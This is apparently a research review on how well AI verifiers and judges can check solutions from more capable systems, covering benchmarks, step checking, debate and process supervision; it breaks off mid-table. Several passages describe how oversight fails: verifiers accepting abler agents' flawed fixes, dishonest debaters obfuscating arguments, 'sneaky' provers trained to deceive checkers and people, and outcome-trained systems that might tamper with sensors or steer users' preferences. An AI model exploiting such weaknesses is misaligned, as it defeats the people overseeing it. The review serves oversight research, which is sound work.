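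JudgeBench scores have since risen a long way. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both chose the correct response in 93.1% of pairs. The paper counted a single showing of each pair, which is more lenient than the original scoring. But GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, scored 71.7% under the same rules, so the leniency can't account for most of the rise. If the argument is right, we should expect such a rise, because newer models can solve many more of these questions. For the same reason, JudgeBench now provides little evidence about how the best models judge problems they can't solve.

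Li and colleagues mainly studied JEV, a commercial verifier that returns a verdict with probabilities but no written reasoning. It came within about two points of GPT-6 at judging the quality of chat responses or whether a supplied text supports an answer. It was 14 points behind in mathematics and 28 behind on logic puzzles. They conclude that JEV does well where a verifier can judge directly from the text and badly where it has to derive or check a result.

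### Accepting the errors of abler systems

Verifiers can also accept faulty work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had the same three language models judge software fixes written by 35 versions of a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code. The fixes addressed 250 real problems in public software, and a fix counted as successful if it passed the software's tests. The verifiers accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, even among failed fixes for the same problem.

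In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, the rank correlation between a version's success rate and how often its failures were accepted averaged 0.94. These results are observational, so something other than ability may explain them. The tests can also fail a sound fix, and accepting that fix would be correct.

This looks like what Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics, where strong solvers' wrong solutions read more convincingly. A pure re-solver would fail differently, since two programmers rarely write the same wrong fix. A verifier that judges a solution by how it reads when it can't solve the problem will reject fewer sound solutions than a re-solver but accept more faulty ones.

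### More attempts, more time and more verifiers

A verifier's ability can improve with more time to reason. Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% on JudgeBench with little time to reason and 80.9% with the most. Calculators, search engines and code execution can also raise a verifier's solve rate. Even with more time and these tools, some problems remain too hard for it. The solver can usually have the same time and tools, so the gap between solver and verifier may stay as wide as before.

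Extra attempts are of limited help. Suppose a model gets a problem right once in 100 attempts on average. If it makes 300 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is right, but the model can't tell which. Voting won't pick it out either, because any wrong answer that appears in 5% of attempts would get more votes.

A re-solver could also use the solver's answer, accepting it if it appears anywhere among the 300 attempts. It would accept a correct answer 95% of the time. But it would also accept a wrong answer 26% of the time if it gives that answer once in 1,000 attempts, and almost always if it gives it once in 20. So this rule works only when the verifier would hardly ever make the solver's mistakes. If the verifier's solve rate is zero, no number of attempts will help.

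Adding other models as verifiers provides less new evidence than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared six leading models at choosing the better of two responses. Their errors overlapped so much that the six provided about as much evidence as two independent verifiers. The errors of models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and the usual formula for correlated measurements gives almost the same result, 6/(1 + 5 × 0.42) = 1.9. Adding five openly available models raised the total to the equivalent of between three and four independent verifiers, though a more varied panel did not always vote more accurately.

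A verifier could instead recognise when a case is too hard for it and pass that case to a more capable verifier. Li and colleagues tried this with JEV, accepting its verdict when it was confident and otherwise asking GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, the combination sent 31% of cases to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. But this method needs a more capable verifier, and nobody has one for the most capable system.

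A verifier can also be confident when it is wrong. Li and colleagues asked JEV and two OpenAI models whether long answers contained false claims, without giving them a source to check against. The models agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was above 90%.

### Where reference answers come from

Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest a simple remedy, giving the verifier a correct answer. This works, but somebody has to find that answer first, so the verifier can check only the problems that whoever supplies the answer can solve.

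Reference answers can also contain mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the references for the 40 older questions in the study. The researchers checked them and found that 15 gave a wrong answer or reached the right one through invalid reasoning. Anyone who used the benchmark with those references was grading some correct responses against faulty references.

People don't have to write the references. Using GPT-4o's answers as references, after human graders had confirmed they were correct, gave an agreement of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for human references. This saves work on questions that people can grade. For harder questions the method is circular, because confirming that an AI's answer is correct was the original task.

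### Testing an answer without finding it

An answer test avoids the ceiling altogether when one exists. The clearest example is a test for matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Suppose a solver multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and reports the product C. The standard method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test does not compute the product at all:

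1. Choose a column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 at random.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two resulting columns are the same.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about n² multiplications, and each round does this three times, so a round takes about 3n².

If C is correct, it always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is that nonzero entry times r's entry j, plus terms that don't involve r's entry j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of r's entry j makes the total zero, so a single round misses the error at most half the time.

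For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the solver reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects C. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the verifier misses the error. The verifier has to choose r after it receives C, because a solver that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without being detected.

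The probability that twenty independent rounds all miss an error is at most 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the standard method takes a billion. A verifier can therefore check products that it would not have time to compute.

Freivalds' test shows that a verifier can sometimes check answers it couldn't have produced, so verification isn't always limited by the verifier's ability to solve the problem. This is consistent with the argument, which is only about re-solving. How much such tests help depends on which tasks have them.

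| Answer | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a large number | Multiply them | Nothing |
| A delivery route of 100 km that visits every customer | Follow the route and add up the distances | Whether there is a shorter one |
| A computer program | Run it on sample inputs | What it does on all other inputs |
| The number of ways to seat guests under given rules | None in general | Whether the count is right |
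| "This equation has no whole-number solutions" | Try some numbers | All the numbers not tried |
| A forecast for 2040 | Wait | Everything until then |
| A plan for a research programme | None that experts agree on | Whether it is a good plan |

Tests are most useful when the answer is an object that has to meet stated conditions. They are least useful for claims that nothing better exists, that something is impossible, or that a plan is wise. Many of the tasks people would want a more capable system to help with involve claims like these.

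A solver can sometimes make a claim testable by supplying more than the answer. Suppose it says that 18 is the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 198. The verifier can confirm by division that 18 goes into both, but that doesn't rule out a larger number. To rule one out, the solver can add that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. The verifier can check this without knowing how to find the 4 and the 5. But this is a short proof, so the verifier has to judge an inference as well as an answer.

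### Solving easier related problems

A verifier that can't solve a problem may still be able to solve similar ones. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, used this to judge solutions to research-level mathematics problems. They give a model the problem and one proposed solution as a worked example, then ask it to solve related questions whose answers are already known. The solution's score is the share of attempts that succeed. Correct solutions should score higher because the model can apply their methods to the related questions, while wrong ones should mislead it or not help.

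One of the problems asks for a quantity that describes a symmetry structure called D₈. A wrong solution correctly reduces the problem to counting certain sets, but then confuses them with other objects and gets 170 instead of 11,504. A related question asks for the same quantity for another structure, E₇. A model that follows the wrong solution is likely to repeat the confusion on this question, and the researchers can detect it there.

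Mathematicians wrote 70 problems with up to two related questions each. For each problem, the researchers collected nine solutions by language models, four correct and five incorrect. They left out voting because the validity of a research solution often doesn't depend on a single short answer. They mainly compared their method with having the same models grade the solutions directly, using 64 runs for both methods.

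With GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, the top-ranked solution was correct for 67.2% of problems under direct grading and 76.3% under the new method. The difference is about six problems out of 70, so some of it may be chance, but the three other models also improved, by 2 to 14 points. The new method also graded human experts' solutions, which tend to be terse, more fairly. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one for only 49% of problems when grading directly and 83% when using related questions.

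The method depends heavily on suitable related questions. The model solves questions that are too easy and fails those that are too hard, whatever example it sees. On competition problems, which were easier for the model, direct grading's top choice was correct for 93.5% of problems, compared with 85.6% for this method. The verifier's ability therefore still sets a limit, but the limit now depends on what it can solve when shown a good example.

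The related questions also need known answers, and each set of problem, related questions and solutions cost about 600 dollars. Son and colleagues tried having Google's Gemini 3 Pro write the related questions instead, and kept only those to which three models gave the same answer. With GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, this raised top-choice accuracy from 45.0% to 72.1%. However, a language model decided which solutions counted as correct in that experiment. Checking that three models agree is also a form of re-solving, so it works only for related questions that those models can answer.

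Also, a good score shows only that a solution teaches a useful method. A solution with the right method and a mistake in the last line could still help the model with the related questions, while a correct solution that relies on a property specific to D₈ might not help at all.

When grading directly, GPT-OSS-120B gave correct solutions higher scores on average than incorrect ones even on the hardest problems, where almost all of its own 64 attempts failed. The gap was much smaller than on easier problems. Since the model could rarely reach the right answer itself, it was probably using the reasoning in the solutions to tell them apart.

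## Whether step checking reaches further

A verifier that checks steps doesn't need an answer of its own, so step checking might work on problems that the verifier cannot solve. A well-known puzzle shows how. Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. Most people try a few arrangements, fail, and learn nothing from the failures. A solver hands in this:

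1. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.
2. Adjacent squares have different colours, so each domino covers one square of each colour.
3. So 31 dominoes cover 31 squares of each colour.
4. The board doesn't have 31 squares of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover it.

Someone who would never have thought of counting colours can still judge all four steps.

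The argument for step checking generalises from such cases. Some solutions are too hard for a verifier to find, but a solver can write them in steps that are easy enough for the verifier to judge reliably. Since a solution whose steps are all valid is correct, the verifier can tell good solutions from bad ones on problems it could not solve itself. Developers then only need to get solvers to write in this way.

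The safest part of this argument is the inference that a solution is correct if its steps are valid, although checking individual lines can miss an omitted case or a misread question. The other parts depend on what verifiers can judge and what solvers will write.

### Judging steps in olympiad solutions

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HARD2VERIFY*, tested verifiers on problems near the limit of what models could then solve. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. They kept 200 of the solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Most of the problems ask for a proof or something else that can't be checked by comparing short answers. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. They marked a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake, used a result without justifying it, or relied on an earlier error. By this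 standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

GPT-5 was the best of the 29 verifiers. Its true positive and true negative rates averaged 86.5% on single steps and 89.7% on whole solutions, which count as faulty if any step is wrong. Weaker verifiers approved almost everything. Pandit and colleagues' averages imply that Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the incorrect ones. The ranking of verifiers roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, so the researchers suggest that step checking may require some minimum solving ability.

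Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions better than it could have by re-solving the problems, but much of its success probably came from checking work no better than its own. Only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. A re-solver that succeeded so rarely would accept about 6% of sound solutions. Even if it rejected every faulty one, the average of its acceptance rate for sound solutions and its rejection rate for faulty ones could not exceed 53%. Claude's average on whole solutions was 78%. However, 68 of the faulty solutions were Claude's own, and all three models found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Claude was poor at noticing errors by the two stronger solvers, which is the ability that matters for overseeing more capable systems.

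OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B checked single steps more accurately when it reasoned at length instead of briefly. Its F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates, rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 brief checks by a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, made almost no difference.

### Comparing how well models judge and how well they solve

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three solvers verify its own solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model wrote correctly with the share it later labelled correctly. On all but a few problems, the model did better at labelling. They conclude that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best solvers.

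This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a verifier can label many steps correctly without skill. If it calls every step correct, it is right as often as the solver, and it has to catch only a few errors to do better. Llama 3.3 70B missed nine out of ten incorrect steps, yet its two rates imply that it labelled about 61% of all steps correctly, more than the 58% that the far stronger solvers had written correctly. When a solver gets only 20% of its steps right, a verifier that guesses at random labels about 50% of them correctly.

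The labelling rule also helps the verifier. Every step that relies on an error counts as incorrect, so a verifier that finds one early mistake can label many later steps correctly without examining them. Finally, each model checked its own work, so the comparison can't show whether a weaker model would catch a stronger model's errors.

### Answers to unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried verification on questions that had no reference answer. They collected 500 that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Most were about mathematics and science, and some were about subjects such as history and science fiction.

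To choose a verifier, Nie and colleagues first turned to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of these correctly and judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. The researchers also found that judging improved faster than answering as models became more capable.

These two percentages are hard to compare, for much the same reason as in Pandit and colleagues' study. Judging from the reported figures, only 65 of the 500 answers in the main test of verifiers were correct, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time, more often than any verifier tested.

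The share of accepted answers that were correct is a more useful measure. In the verifier that did best on it, two models checked each answer in three stages. They guessed the question from the answer and compared it with the real one, then looked for factual and logical errors, then judged whether the answer was correct and complete. An answer had to pass every check by both models. The verifier accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct. That is 40%, compared with 13% of all answers, but the verifier rejected 49 of the 65 correct answers.

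On the unsolved questions, a verifier of this kind accepted 144 answers. People were able to check 91 of them and confirmed only 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. The verifier missed this error, which a reader with a library catalogue could have caught without any skill at hard reasoning.

### Grading olympiad proofs

The least encouraging evidence comes from *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, early 2025), which gave five models proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. The correct proofs came from an online forum. The wrong ones were written by models, and each contained a plain fallacy, such as proving a general claim by example. The study also asked the five models to pick the correct proof from a pair.

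| Model | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proof picked from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| o1 | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 45% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 26% | 31% | 52% |

Three of the models accepted wrong proofs more often than correct ones. None of the five could write a fully correct solution to more than 4% of the problems, so the results reasonably reflect how verifiers perform on problems far beyond their ability. Style may have made the results worse, since people wrote all the correct proofs and models wrote all the wrong ones. Son and colleagues later found that a model grading directly tended to underrate experts' terse solutions.

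Models then improved quickly. In Huang and colleagues' late-2025 test, GPT-5-mini accepted most correct olympiad proofs and rejected most incorrect ones. The 2026 results are better than those in the table but still well short of expert grading.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to produce 48 solutions. Experts and 14 models graded these from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even when given a correct proof and a marking scheme. Without the proof and marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53.

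Ospanov and colleagues explain the drop by saying that a model without these materials has to derive a solution as well as grade one. If so, the models were relying on solving ability, and checking the steps was not enough. But another possible reason is that a grader without a marking scheme can find the flaw in a proof and still not know how many points to deduct.

They also trained two models on artificially flawed proofs with known grades. The smaller one, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the correct proof and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 when it didn't. The second gain may have been so small because the model had to grade without reasoning first. Fan and colleagues saw a similarly small gain without written reasoning.

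Studies of more advanced mathematics have found similar gaps. For graph theory, the mathematics of networks, *GTBench* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.50 between an AI judge and human experts, compared with 0.68 between experts. The judge was more lenient than people towards short, plausible proofs that were wrong. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses results from research papers, experts reviewed 44 of the proofs that an AI judge had accepted and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proofs. These percentages don't measure how many correct proofs the judge rejected.

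*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap, openly available models agreed with pass-or-fail grades as well as the leading models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Verifying a proof may therefore not require the most capable model. But matching the leading models doesn't help on proofs where those models are themselves unreliable.

### When judging a step takes expertise

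A short step can be as hard to judge as a long solution. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof in which Claude Sonnet 4 used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly certain sequences of numbers are spread, but handled one case and ignored another. A fairly strong verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step. The human experts rejected it because they saw which case was missing and which details the theorem needed. Seeing this takes much of the knowledge needed to write the proof.

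In its mathematical theory of verifiers, *Verify to Amplify* assumes that someone can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps alone. This is reasonable in mathematics because a solver can always split a difficult step into smaller ones, in the extreme down to a formal proof, though this makes the solution longer.

Step checking may not be possible at all outside mathematics. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) distinguish between knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained from seeing many examples. A radiologist may recognise a tumour after seeing thousands of scans. She can say that the shadow has an irregular edge and that such edges usually mean cancer, but a layperson can't judge either claim by thinking about it. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many answers without being able to write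 out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. AI systems also learn from examples, so some of their knowledge may be of this kind.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even when every step is easy, there may be too many to check. *Debate* is one proposed solution. Two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. They break their arguments into smaller claims, then keep breaking down one disputed claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check. If each system can always point to the bad step in the other's argument, the judge has to check only a tiny part of it.

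Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

For example, a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. The debater argues that it has no prime factor up to 45 and none from 46 to 89, and that any composite number of this size has a prime factor below 90. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1, and a computer quickly finds that the remainder isn't 1. So one of the two claims about its factors must be wrong, but this test doesn't show which.

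A few divisions are enough to factor 8,051 into 83 × 97. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, which has 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is composite, but finding a factor is far too difficult. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range of possible factors, and the honest debater never knows which part to challenge.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this exact trick to defeat debate, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments about factors. They are more worried about a general method that worked on their physics questions. The debater asserts a related claim that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, then defends it with another such claim, and so on. After many rounds, either the claim under discussion happens to be true or the debater has collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them, and the debater doesn't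 need to know which has happened.

Suppose a judge sees two arguments of 10,000 steps each, one sound and the other with a single bad step. The judge has time to check 100 steps of each, chosen at random. The chance of finding the bad step is 1%, so 99% of the time both arguments look perfect. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 9,500 steps. The honest debater can only say that some step must be wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about the sound argument.

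Random checks work much better when an argument can survive a few mistakes. If the conclusion fails only when at least 500 of the 10,000 steps are wrong, 100 random checks will miss all the errors in a failed argument less than 1% of the time.

Debate is unnecessary if a verifier can check all 10,000 steps and judge each one well. The danger is greatest when the full argument is too long for anyone to write out, or when its steps are matters of judgment. In the honest physics arguments, the honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

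### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which nobody has to find the bad step. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely various claims are to be true. It works like this:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that is larger on average when the estimator's probability favours its answer.
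2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the earlier one in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them. If the difference is in the other direction, the prover loses points.
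5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to judge directly, and this judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

The stakes increase every round, so a prover that exposes an error late in the debate more than recovers its earlier losses.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and give all ten together a 0% chance, which rejects the conclusion without locating the error. To benefit, the prover must find a subclaim for which 90% is badly wrong. It will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the estimate will be off by only about one point.

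Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that stops it from gaining much, on average, by giving wrong answers. The estimator needs more computing than the prover, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so each round can have only a few. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim it raises and its argument is *stable*.

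Stability means that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If the probability that each subclaim is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance that at least one is wrong.

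The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With six rounds, that is 64 debates if ρ is 2 and a million if ρ is 10.

A prover who relies on an unstable argument loses, even if the argument is correct. This protects the judge against obfuscation, but an honest prover may be unable to win with a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters. Mathematical proofs often have this structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could require computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

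There are no experiments yet. The theorem assumes that the person's judgments in the last round are correct, and it guarantees good results on average, not for each question. It proves only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof's procedure for constructing it needs the true answers, so it cannot be used in practice, and nobody knows whether ordinary training would find an estimator as good. The paper's history also shows how hard checking an argument can be. An early version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem's proof fail, and three of the present authors found and corrected the mistake.

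### Training solvers to write checkable solutions

Rewarding a solver only for correct answers does nothing to make its reasoning easy to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to change this with a training game between a strong model and a much smaller verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The strong model plays both a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the game repeats.

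The training also affected how accurately people judged solutions, although they took no part in it. Kirchner and colleagues asked people to judge solutions in limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the sneaky prover became better at deceiving them, and their accuracy on its solutions fell.

The model trained in the game also got fewer grade-school mathematics problems right, 60% compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. A developer who wants the most capable system possible would have good reason not to train it this way.

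Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose using separate models to solve problems and to write up the solutions. They first train a solver for correctness alone. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it has to argue for a wrong answer, and Kim and Lee give it the right one so that it can avoid it.

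On a test of grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A model trained in the ordinary game from the same starting point got only 22.3%, but it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. Kim and Lee observed that the translated solutions tended to become shorter and better organised, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check.

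Both games score a solution by its final answer, so the verifier may not be learning to check steps. The games also require problems with known answers. To use them to oversee more capable systems, developers would have to train on problems people can solve and hope that the solver keeps writing clearly on problems people can't solve.

Separating solving from translating creates another difficulty, because the translator has to justify whatever answer it receives, even a wrong one. Kim and Lee's training deals with this by penalising convincing translations of wrong solutions, which is possible because the right answers are known. On an unsolved problem, a reader would have to trust that the translator could tell when the solver was wrong and had learned to make those solutions less convincing.

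## What this implies for process supervision

Process supervision, which trains models on feedback about individual steps, has three stages:

1. People or programs label each step in a large set of solutions as sound or faulty.
2. A developer trains a process reward model on these labels so that it can score the steps of new solutions.
3. The developer uses the scores to choose among a solver's attempts or to train the solver itself.

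Suppose a process reward model gives each line of Ana's faulty solution a probability of being sound: 0.98, 0.97, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.60. Multiplying these gives the solution a score of about 0.02. A sound five-line solution with 0.98 for every line scores about 0.90, so the developer would choose that one. The developer can also use the scores to train the solver through *reinforcement learning*, in which the solver makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

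Outcome supervision needs only one label per solution, usually whether the final answer matches a reference answer. A developer can either train an *outcome reward model* to predict that label or reward the solver directly for matching answers.

### The first large comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems. One version of the model was trained to imitate solutions written by people. Another was given five example solutions and then trained only on whether its answers were right. With majority voting, the imitation-trained version got 22.3% of answers wrong and the answer-trained version 23.5%. Among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of the imitation-trained version's contained a faulty step, compared with 19.8% of the answer-trained version's.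 For example, one solution correctly doubled a daily total but gave the reason that "there are 2 days in a day".

Using reward models to choose among 96 solutions lowered these rates, but a gap remained between the two solvers. Faulty steps appeared in 12.4% of right answers from the answer-trained solver and 3.8% of those from a solver trained with step labels. Both figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if a fault counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if it counted when at least one did.

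Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model only on final answers, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels 77%. They suspect the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. Training a solver against this reward model, instead of directly against the answers, cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to simple mathematics, where a faulty step rarely leads to the right answer.

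*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH. A process reward model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 then chose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

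The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model instead of human labellers to label the same solutions either by step or by outcome. Step labels produced better reward models at every amount of data tested.

The large reward model also regularly found correct solutions to problems that the solver got right in only a few percent of attempts. Voting would usually miss these solutions. Both models were based on GPT-4, so the reward model probably couldn't have re-solved such problems reliably either. Lightman and colleagues didn't train the solver with these scores, and OpenAI said it was unknown how far the results would apply outside mathematics.

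### The case for using it in oversight

Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, had already argued for process supervision on other grounds in its April 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. The essay starts from tasks whose outcomes aren't available for training, such as forecasting decades ahead, making policy and doing theoretical research. People often trust such work because of how it was done. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched many such telescopes unfold.

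Ought also argues that process supervision is safer. A system trained on outcomes learns to raise some measure of success. If it becomes capable enough, tampering with a sensor or misleading the people who report results may be easier than doing the work. Under process supervision, supervisors judge each action in advance, so they don't reward an action for its later effect on the measure.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' reported satisfaction. It could increase its reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that this idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training rewards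 each action only by its own rating, but the people giving that rating can consider the action's long-term effects.

Lightman and colleagues also argue that safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, which may discourage developers from using them. In their experiments, process supervision improved performance, so developers would have a reason to adopt it even apart from safety.

Ought's proposal depends on dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, check each study's population and design, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. A supervisor could judge each subtask separately. But Ought expected strong pressure to train whole systems on their results, because this can nearly always improve performance on whatever the developer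 measures. With that training, the parts stop having clear roles, and supervisors can no longer judge them separately.

### What a step label depends on

A step's label can come from examining the step or from seeing how the solution ended. Uesato and colleagues point out that even a person who judges steps may be relying on the steps' outcomes. If the labels depend on known answers, process supervision has the same limit as re-solving against an answer key. Process supervision can therefore extend to problems the supervisor can't solve only if its labels come from checking the steps.

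A reward model trained on answer-based labels might learn to check steps, and then check them on problems without known answers. The verifiers trained with TIPS learned to locate errors from feedback only on their verdicts. If a reward model does learn this, it has become the step checker, and its developers need evidence that it still judges well on those harder problems.

The early work on process supervision provided little such evidence. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a study by Ought, distinguishes supervision where the correct answer is known from supervision where people can judge the reasoning only by its own logic, but in its experiments the developers always had the correct answer.

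### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues gave the people who labelled steps the final answers, to help them resolve their own misunderstandings. The researchers also used the known answers to choose which solutions to label, mostly selecting ones that the current reward model rated highly but that had wrong answers. A labeller who compared the answers would therefore know there was an error to find. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, annotators had a full reference solution.

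These labels still provide more information than comparing answers would, because a reference answer doesn't show which step is wrong. But neither study tested whether people could label steps in problems they couldn't solve. The experts who labelled ProcessBench found errors less accurately when they were unsure how to solve the problem, which suggests that hiding the answers would have made the labels worse.

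The time needed for human labeling also limits process supervision. In Pandit and colleagues' study, mathematicians took about 16 minutes to label each step of an olympiad solution. At that rate, 800,000 labels would take over 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred years of full-time work for one person. Solutions beyond the olympiad level would take longer, and fewer people could judge them.

### Labels from rollouts

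To avoid this cost, *Math-Shepherd* (2023) scores a step by how often a model reaches the reference answer when it continues from that step. Each continuation is called a *rollout*. If k of N rollouts succeed, the step's soft label is k/N. Its hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

This is re-solving, starting partway through the problem. The model works out the rest, and nothing in the procedure examines the step. The table uses invented counts to show what could happen with eight rollouts from three possible lines in a solution to Ana's problem.

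| Line | Sound? | Rollouts that reach 4 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "44 is divisible by 4, so the number of notebooks is too." | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |
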